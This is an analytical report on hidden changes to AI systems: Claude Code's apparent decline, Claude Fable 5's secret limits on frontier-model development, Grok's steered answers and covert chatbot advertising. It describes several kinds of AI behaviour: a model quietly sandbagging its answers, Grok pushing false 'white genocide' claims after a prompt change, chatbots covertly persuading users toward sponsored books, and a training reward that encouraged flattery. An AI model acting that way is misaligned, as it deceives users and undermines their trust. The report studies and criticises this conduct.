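Chance cannot explain these differences. By the sample-size formula, about 60 independent edits from each period are enough to detect the rise from 6.2% to 24.2%. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and more than 14,000 in each of the others. Edits in the same session resemble each other, but even a design effect of 10 would leave the equivalent of about 116 independent edits in the first period and more than 1,400 in each of the others.

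Vanik also wrote a script to detect when Claude Code stopped too early. It searched the last message of each turn for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", and prompted Claude Code to keep working if it found one. The script did this 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and, according to the report, never before that.

Claude Code stopped saving readable reasoning in early March, so the report estimates the reasoning's length from each block's signature, a coded string that stays in the log when the text is missing. In 7,146 blocks with both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. By this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in the period up to 8 February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March.

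### What Anthropic confirmed

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, but he named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning itself. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had switched the default to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. In early March it had lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. Anthropic had announced the effort change in a Claude Code dialog, and users could reverse it.

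A fuller explanation followed on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March–7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

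Anthropic had lowered the effort because some users waited so long for an answer that Claude Code seemed frozen. In its own tests, the lower effort had produced only slightly worse results.

The bug came from a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The model therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

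The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic said that none of this had affected its API endpoints. It had begun investigating in early March, but at first it found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor testing reproduced the problems.

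Users were therefore right that Claude Code had changed. But the three changes explain little of what Vanik's logs show. The instruction to write less came two weeks after the logs ended, and the bug overlapped with only their last seven days. The lower effort began on 4 March, when reads per edit had already fallen to about 3. More than 90% of the estimated fall in reasoning length also came before March.

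### The fall before March

In the week of 26 January, Claude Code read 21.8 files per edit. The figures for the next four weeks were 6.3, 5.2, 2.8 and 3.2. The largest drop happened before 9 February, the date of the earliest change Cherny named. The logs cover only three days of the first week, so a few unusual sessions could have produced its high figure. Even so, the ratio could evidently shift a lot without any change that Anthropic has acknowledged.

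Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible explanation for the rest of the drop in February. Vanik wrote that the problems persisted with adaptive thinking turned off and effort at its maximum, but he did not say when he had chosen those settings, so they may not have been in effect in February.

Claude Code may also have begun reading less because of an openly announced upgrade to a new model, Opus 4.6. If Vanik switched to Opus 4.6 when it came out, most of his baseline came from an older model. Several people on Hacker News found Opus 4.6 hastier than Opus 4.5, and one had noticed this in Amazon's coding tool, which none of Anthropic's three changes would have affected. The report does not give separate figures for each model, which would have tested this explanation.

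Later on 6 April, Cherny, posting as bcherny, described a problem that neither explanation covers. He had read five transcripts from another user, whose requests all used high effort. On the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and wrote that his team was investigating. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the user soon reported similar poor results without it. Anthropic's report of 23 April does not mention adaptive thinking.

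### Changes in the developers' own work

Vanik changed how he used Claude Code during the same period. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, on two parts of one codebase. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. He wrote about the same number of prompts each month (5,608 in February and 5,701 in March), so he probably gave each session less attention.

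The work may also have become harder. Vanik had merged 191,000 lines of code in one weekend, and one commenter on Hacker News suggested that the result was too tangled for any model to maintain. In March about a quarter of the requests came from subagents, which the main agent launches to handle part of a job. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis might have counted this as an edit to an unread file. The report does not explain how it handled such cases.

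The expansion came too late to explain February's decline, but it could have contributed to the further decline in March. Its size is uncertain because some of February's records are probably missing. The report counts 1,498 requests in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes part of the increase to a worse model making mistakes and retrying. But a prompt normally produces at least one request, and February had 5,608 prompts. Vanik also mentions that Claude had deleted most of his January logs.

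The early-stopping script is weaker evidence than the jump from 0 to 173 hits suggests. Vanik added each phrase after Claude Code had used it in an incident, so the script could not have caught that phrase earlier. The report says there were no hits in the "entire history" before 8 March, which might mean that he also searched the old logs, but it describes no such search. The report also doesn't adjust the total of 173 for the larger number of sessions, and its own breakdowns add up to different totals, 149 by category and 176 by day.

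Cherny warned that hidden reasoning might have misled the analysis, because a model reading the logs could count hidden reasoning as absent. This cannot explain the February fall, since the text was visible until 4 March. The later estimates are less certain, because they depend on the relationship between signature and text staying the same after the text was hidden. Cherny's reply also implies that the visible text had been a summary. If so, the signature predicts the length of the summary, which may not vary with the length of the reasoning.

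A model wrote the report, which matters less for the counts because anyone with the logs could check them. The interpretation deserves more caution, because Vanik already believed that Claude Code had become worse, and a sycophantic model would have agreed with him.

The logs also all seem to come from one heavy user. The University of Washington's public log collection, *SyFI TraceLab*, has a similar number of sessions (8,058), but from 52 people. A fall in reads per edit across many of those people would be much harder to attribute to one person's projects.

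| What users claimed | What Anthropic confirmed | What it denied or left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less | Adaptive thinking from 9 February; lower default effort from 4 March | Turns with no reasoning even at high effort |
| It read fewer files before editing | Nothing specific | The fall to about 3 reads per edit before 4 March |
| It became forgetful | The bug of 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness before 26 March |
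| Usage limits ran out sooner | The same bug; tighter limits at busy times | Denied that a change to its cache was a regression |
| Hiding the reasoning concealed a reduction | Claude Code no longer displayed reasoning by default | Denied that hiding it reduced it |
| Anthropic rationed reasoning to cope with demand | Stretched infrastructure | Denied that it degrades models to serve demand |

### How overlapping changes misled users

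An invented example shows why people looking for one cause reached different conclusions. Suppose 10% of sessions went badly in February. Lower effort raises this to 15%, and the bug adds 20 percentage points, but only in sessions left idle for an hour.

One developer leaves 30% of her sessions idle, so from 26 March the bug raises her share of bad sessions by 6 points, to 21%. On 1 April she switches back to high effort, and the figure falls to 16%. That is still worse than the 15% she had at medium effort in mid-March, so she reasonably concludes from her own sessions that effort was not the problem. Another developer never leaves a session idle, so his figure returns to 10% when he switches, and he concludes, just as reasonably from his sessions, that effort was the whole problem.

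Commenters on Hacker News disagreed in much the same way. One wrote that raising the effort level and turning off adaptive thinking had restored the old performance, while another complained that Claude Code still rushed to finish at high effort. Anthropic's engineers had the same difficulty, even though they had much better records. Cherny's reply on 6 April did not mention the bug, which had been active for 11 days by then.

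Usage limits were even harder to interpret. The bug made Claude Code resend text that it would otherwise have reused from a cache, and Anthropic believes this made users reach their limits sooner. On 26 March, the day the bug began, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster at busy times. VentureBeat reports that on 6 March Anthropic had cut the lifetime of some cached text from an hour to five minutes. A developer who reached the limit sooner than usual on 27 March could not have known which change was responsible.

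Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its report of 17 September, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. An observer who could not identify the affected requests would have needed about 39 times as much data to detect this error as to detect one affecting every request. Unlike the 2025 faults, which were in the systems that served the models, the 2026 faults were in Claude Code itself,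 so comparing it with direct API access could have helped to locate them.

Fixed tests are not affected by changes in a developer's workload, but they can miss problems that depend on how people work. MarginLab, an independent tracker, ran 50 coding tasks a day on Claude Code, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, and reported nothing unusual in early April. A short task that never sits idle would not trigger the March bug. Small changes are also hard to detect with 50 tasks a day. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 47% would require about 4,300 runs from each period, or 87 days of testing before the change and 87 after it. Repeating the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, but the instruction to write less lasted only four days.

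Another test raised a false alarm. On 12 April the operator of BridgeBench, a test of how often models invent facts, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher quoted by VentureBeat, found that the score on the six shared tasks had barely moved, from 87.6% to 85.4%.

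### Whether Anthropic was trying to save money

Many users believed that Anthropic had made Claude Code worse to save computing power. They had some reason to suspect this, since the company had openly tightened session limits to manage demand. It also told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, that rapid growth had "stretched" its infrastructure. But in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, it denied that the changes to Claude Code's default reasoning had anything to do with a shortage of computing power.

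Vanik also alleged that Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers. He compared the median signature length at different hours of the day. After 8 March, the median for the best hour was 8.8 times that for the worst, up from 2.6 times before, and he cited this as a sign of rationing. But the best hour, 1 a.m. Pacific time, had only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next best had 50, while every other hour had at least 278. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before. Estimated reasoning was also shorter outside working hours than during them, contrary to the complaint that quality was worst during the American working day.

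A commenter in the Hacker News thread asked for a better test that would send the same prompts through both a subscription and the API. Repeating this test at busy and quiet times, with identical settings, could show whether Anthropic was limiting subscribers' reasoning, but not why.

Lowering the default effort reduces reasoning, which gives users faster answers and makes their allowances last longer, but also frees capacity on Anthropic's servers. The logs would look the same whichever of these effects the company cared about most. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models doesn't settle this either, because changing the default effort doesn't change the model. Anthropic did disclose the lower default, unlike the limits it later placed on Claude Fable 5.

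Vanik calculated that a model that reasons too little makes so many mistakes, and needs so many retries, that it uses more computing power overall. If he was right, lowering the effort was a poor way to save money, which complicates the accusation, though Anthropic might still have expected it to work. In May, after Anthropic had secured more computing power from SpaceX, Orosz (2026) was still asking in *The Pulse* whether a shortage had been the real reason for the change. Anthropic's internal records could show why it chose the new default, but developers' logs cannot.

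## The undisclosed limits in Claude Fable 5

Developers who suspected that Claude Code had changed could compare new logs with old ones. Users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had no logs from before one of its safeguards took effect, because the safeguard had been in place since launch. It made the model less useful for developing frontier language models. Anthropic had disclosed this policy in a long technical document, but users were not notified when the safeguard affected their requests.

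### What Anthropic published

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Before releasing Fable 5 to the public, the company added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. The launch announcement listed only these three categories.

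A fourth appeared in Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card, where Anthropic reports its safety tests. It covered work such as building the software for a model's initial training, or designing chips for machine learning. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small set of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

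People learned of the limits by reading the card rather than by measuring the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits a reader, Jonathon Ready, with pointing out the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers were protesting on social media within hours of the release. On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the limits visible, and the next day it revised the card.

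Under the revised policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), requests flagged in the company's apps go to an Opus model, and the user receives a notice. Flagged API requests return a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has chosen to have another model answer. The revised Section 1.5 no longer contains the 0.03% estimate.

The hidden version could have been active for only about three days, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether on 12 June. The suspension followed a US government directive about the model's cybersecurity abilities, a separate matter described in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

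### Anthropic's reasons

In the original card, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against people willing to break the terms. After the backlash, a spokesperson added that Anthropic had a national security reason, which was to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

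Anthropic gave separate reasons for hiding the limits in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which meant fewer false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake) and an earlier release. In the same statement, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that the visible version would catch more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

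These reasons are plausible, but the secrecy also kept honest users from finding the safeguard's mistakes. Notifying users when a safeguard is triggered helps attackers learn what triggers it, but also lets researchers report when it has blocked something harmless.

### The critics' case

This loss of feedback is one of the main objections in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, and users' complaints had helped the company improve them. Users could not complain about false positives they couldn't see. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" was also unclear, and safety researchers whose work resembled it could not tell whether the limits applied to them. The post warns that Anthropic could quietly widen the limits. Users might notice worse results but would not know whether the limits had widened or the model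 had become worse in general.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic did not also openly send AI research requests to a weaker model, and took the difference as a sign that it was protecting its market position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, wrote that the policy of "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, also quoted by Goldman, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

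Another objection, made in Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, is that the hidden limits plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the constitution, which Anthropic had not changed, Claude should help as well as it can or make its shortcomings clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). OpenAI's Model Spec had likewise continued to prohibit flattery while a new training reward encouraged it.

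The disclosure did not settle why Anthropic imposed the limits. Limiting rivals' model-building serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the motive could be some of each. According to the card, the limits depended on the subject of a request, regardless of how careful the developer was. This fits the commercial explanation slightly better, but it could also fit a safety motive, since Anthropic would have struggled to check the safeguards of every organisation that used its model.

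### How many requests a test would have needed

A single weak answer could not have revealed the limits, since Fable 5 also made ordinary mistakes. Even a switch to a different model can be hard to notice. After the reversal, someone commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

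Anthropic did not publish how much the hidden limits reduced performance. For illustration, suppose that Fable 5 succeeded on 70% of requests without the limits and that the limits cut this to 50% on affected requests. With 0.03% of traffic affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.0003 × 20, or 0.006 percentage points, to 69.994%. By the sample-size formula for rates, comparing general traffic with and without the limits would take

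n per group = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.69994 × 0.30006) / 0.00006² ≈ 915 million requests

A test confined to affected requests would take

n per group = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.20² ≈ 90 requests

Somebody would also have to grade every answer as a success or a failure. An automatic grader that took one second per answer would need 29 years for each group of 915 million. The result would still be useless unless the two groups' tasks were almost equally difficult. If harder tasks lowered one group's success rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, that difference would be larger than the effect of the limits.

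The assumed fall of 20 points is plausible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. If the fallbacks caused the whole gap, they lowered the success rate in those trials by about 18 points. But chance may account for part of the gap, and these fallbacks were visible, so the hidden limits may have lowered the success rate by more or less than that.

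The organisations most affected would have had a much better chance of detecting the limits than the general public. Suppose 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits affected 30% of their requests (0.03% ÷ 0.1%). If they sent ten times the average, the share was 3%.

| Share of the tested requests affected | Fall in success rate (percentage points) | Graded requests per group |
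|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (all traffic) | 0.006 | 915 million |
| 3% (affected organisations, heavy users) | 0.6 | 92,000 |
| 30% (affected organisations, average users) | 6 | 960 |
| 100% (affected requests only) | 20 | 90 |

Pooling records helped the Shipt shoppers, but pooling these organisations' requests with everyone else's would have hidden the effect.

Observers who did not know which subject the limits covered could have divided requests into 1,000 subjects and tested each one. The Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests raises the requirement from 90 requests per subject in each group to about 280, or 280,000 per group in total. That is a lot of data, but far less than testing the overall average would take. But one of the subjects would have to match the limits closely. If the limits affected only a tenth of the requests in a subject, testing that subject alone would take about 26,000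 requests per group. Readers of the card already knew the subject, so they could skip this search.

### Suspicion after the disclosure

The disclosure also made false alarms likely, because anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning now had a reason to suspect sabotage. According to thezvi, many people on social media confidently claimed that the limits affected far more than 0.03% of traffic. He argued that if users worried about hidden interference in 3% of queries and at least 10% of organisations, the worry would do more harm than visibly sending ten times as many requests to a weaker model.

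At the same illustrative rates, the chance that such a suspicion was right would depend on the share of a user's requests that the limits affected. Across all traffic, about 30% of requests fail anyway and the limits add 0.006 percentage points, so they would cause about one failure in 5,000. At an organisation where they affected 30% of requests, the failure rate would rise from 30% to 36%, and the limits would cause one failure in six. For a team whose every request was affected, they would cause two in five. A user could not have known which of these figures applied to them, and no outsider could check Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%.

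### Finding a comparison without an earlier period

All these sample sizes are for comparing two groups, one with the limits and one without. But Fable 5 had the limits from the start, so even a complete daily record of its performance would have shown a steady success rate. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* doubted that people who had never seen the unrestricted model's AI research could easily recognise the restricted model's.

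Users would have had difficulty detecting the limits by comparing answers from before and after Anthropic removed them. Removing a hidden restriction should improve performance, but Anthropic replaced this one with a switch to a weaker model, so answers to the same requests might have become better or worse. The three days before the suspension also left little time to collect data.

If a company restricts particular people, other customers can serve as a baseline. Two organisations could send identical requests to a model and compare their success rates, much as the Instacart shoppers compared prices. Forethought warns that a company could apply hidden changes to one political party, one demographic group or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to discover. An affected person could make the comparison with a few hundred requests if an unaffected person sent the same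 ones, but would have no reason to try without already suspecting a change.

Comparing different customers' answers would probably not have revealed the limits in Fable 5 because, according to the card, they depended on what people asked. Two organisations that asked the same question about training software would both have received the weaker answer, so their results would have matched.

Mythos 5, another version of the model with the same weights, would have been a better baseline. Anthropic describes it as having the relevant safeguards lifted. If these included the limits on model development, giving both versions the same development tasks would have isolated the effect of the safeguards. Only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5, so most users could not run this test. Published scores on general programming tasks could not replace it. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems,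 Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Similar scores would be expected if the limits did not affect ordinary programming, and they do not measure how the limits changed responses to other requests.

Users could have looked for a restriction by comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, a publicly available and generally weaker model. An unusually small lead on model-development tasks would have been grounds for suspicion but not proof, because Fable 5's lead varied widely between ordinary tests. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, and by 15.9 points on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. A two-point lead on model development could have meant that Anthropic had restricted the model, that its training had improved this skill less than others, or that the tasks were too easy or too hard to separate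 the two models.

### What visible fallbacks made measurable

Once Anthropic marked the affected requests, independent testers could separate them from the rest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, describes how they did this for the visible safeguards. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those where a safeguard sent some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 24.0% overall, so the affected tasks do not seem to have been harder in general.

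The testers still had to choose what to measure. Vals AI, an independent testing company, published one set of scores that included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first method gave 93.18% and the second 55.56%. Both figures are accurate. The first measures what a user receives with the fallback turned on, and the second measures what Fable 5 provides alone. Claude Code recorded fallbacks in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

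Visible fallbacks let people measure the safeguards a company reports, but they cannot prove that it has no hidden ones. Forethought therefore proposes that AI companies pledge not to secretly alter answers to selected requests, and that employees who discover a violation report it publicly. It also recommends extending a model's published rules to the whole system around it. Forethought considers the protection from such voluntary promises rather weak and thinks independent verification should eventually replace them.

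## Steered answers: Grok's instructions and hidden advertising

Anthropic's hidden limits made Fable 5 less useful for certain work. A company can also steer a chatbot's answers towards an opinion or a product without making them noticeably worse. In 2025 users quickly noticed two odd influences on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the signs were visible on screen. When experiments used subtler steering, most people did not notice it.

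### Grok's claims about South Africa

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok on X about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For several hours it made false claims about a "white genocide" there in reply to all sorts of requests. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the claims were unrelated to those requests.

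An unchanged chatbot would practically never answer a baseball question by digressing about South Africa, so a single reply was strong evidence of a change, as a single $14.00 payment was at Shipt. Because Grok also replied publicly on X, users could see that strangers were getting the same digression. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, the answers would have been on topic, and readers would have needed to know what Grok used to say to notice a difference.

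xAI supplied the cause. It stated that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok itself told users that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. That fits xAI's statement, but language models often invent such details, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns. xAI did not disclose how the prompt had changed or who had changed it, so outsiders could not check whether the change was unauthorised or what its author wanted.

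The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, IT-Online reports.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

In July, just after xAI released Grok 4, Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The screen showed "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and replied "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, so about 25 of the web pages must have too.

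Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced the result on his first attempt. The Decoder describes similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, while Howard found that less sensitive topics did not trigger them. The behaviour was also inconsistent. One user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, rather than who Grok supported, he got a long answer with a comparison table.

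The evidence came from the log of searches that Grok displayed with its answer. Someone who saw only the answer, "Israel", would have had no reason to suspect that Musk's opinions had influenced it. Users had found an undisclosed influence on Grok 4's answers, but because the model was new, they could not say that anything had changed.

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the obvious place for an instruction to consult Musk's views, and found no mention of him. The prompt instructed Grok to search for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. A prompt recited by a chatbot is weak evidence, but xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. It then added a line to the published prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent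 analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Because xAI published the prompt, outsiders could read the exact wording of that fix and compare prompts across versions. Willison was surprised that Grok 4's prompt allowed well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims, since xAI had removed a similar line from Grok 3's. But outsiders could not explain the searches by reading the prompt, because no instruction in it had caused them. They also cannot tell from xAI's explanation whether anything in training had rewarded agreement with Musk.

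### An experiment with sponsored books

An operator who wants to influence people without being caught would avoid irrelevant speeches and visible searches. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well such covert influence works on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

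Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
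| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it also hid the attempt. Some of these reports were probably guesses, because the published figures imply that about 12% of the search-engine group also reported bias, and the books that group named were sponsored only slightly more often than chance would predict. Hidden persuasion therefore added very few reports. But the people who reported bias when the persuasion was hidden were usually right, since 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

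The chatbots usually persuaded users without lying. When told to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they were far more likely to attach caveats to the unsponsored books. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the experiment did not control which tactics the models used. Fabrication was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books, so a user who checked each sentence for errors might have found nothing wrong.

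Disappointment with their books would not have alerted participants either. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After they revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by one in the search group.

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that chance could explain. This is consistent with earlier research, including *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 study of personalised advertising inside chatbot answers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) summarises that research as showing that users often miss such ads even when the answer discloses them.

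The book experiment involved one short session and a cheap product, and people may be more careful when choosing a mortgage. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed an ordinary way of checking the advice. But they asked every participant directly about bias, a prompt chatbot users seldom get.

Users who do suspect steering can reduce it with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits a study in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their operator gently nudged them. The most effective request cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

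### Why one user rarely notices

A person who asks a chatbot for a book sees only its answer, not what a neutral chatbot would have recommended. About 61% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with about 27% when it described every book neutrally. Persuasion therefore changed the choices of at least 34% of people. But those who chose a sponsored book after the chatbot tried to persuade them could not know whether they would have chosen one anyway.

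Salvi and colleagues could measure the effect because they had both a persuasive-chatbot group and a neutral-chatbot group. By the sample-size formula, 29 people in each group would have been enough to distinguish the two chatbots, or about 180 in each when the persuasion was hidden.

Outside an experiment, users can pool the answers they get to the same question and count how often each product appears. But if the operator steers everyone in the same way, the answers will agree, so users also need unsteered answers for comparison. These might come from subscribers who see no advertising, from a country where advertising has not begun, or from records made before the company started to advertise.

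Personalised answers weaken this comparison because people who see different advertisements also differ in other ways. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain shoe to 40% of runners and 10% of other people, and the shoe's maker advertises mainly to runners. If runners make up 80% of the people who see the advertisement and 20% of those who don't, the chatbot recommends the shoe to 34% of the first group (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 16% of the second. This 18-point gap would look like paid influence even though the advertisement changed none of the answers.

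Chatbots can also steer users through personalisation. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbots tailored their pitch to the reader 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books. A recommendation that mentions a reader's tastes looks to them like good service.

Researchers can avoid some of this with simulated accounts, an approach that *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* calls a sock-puppet audit. They can give two accounts the same history, ask both the same questions and measure how much the answers differ by chance. They can then change one thing about one account and see whether the difference grows. But an invented history may not resemble months of real conversations, so the audit could miss steering that depends on a real history.

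### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and cheap Go plans. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. It labels them as sponsored and at first placed them below the answer. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that in October the company began testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar advertisements from conversations about political campaigning, personal crises and emotional dependence on ChatGPT, among other topics. They also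 ban advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's voice or appearance.

Google extended advertising in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of advertising and that its answers will contain no unsolicited product placements. As of May 2026, Meta's official documents did not disclose any paid placement in Meta AI's answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

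OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that one system selects the advertisements while another writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising service does not delay the answer. This design makes direct influence less likely but does not exclude influence through training. If a company rewarded a model for advertising revenue, much as OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval, the model could learn to favour advertisers without seeing an advertisement. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but an outsider could not tell from the page layout whether it does.

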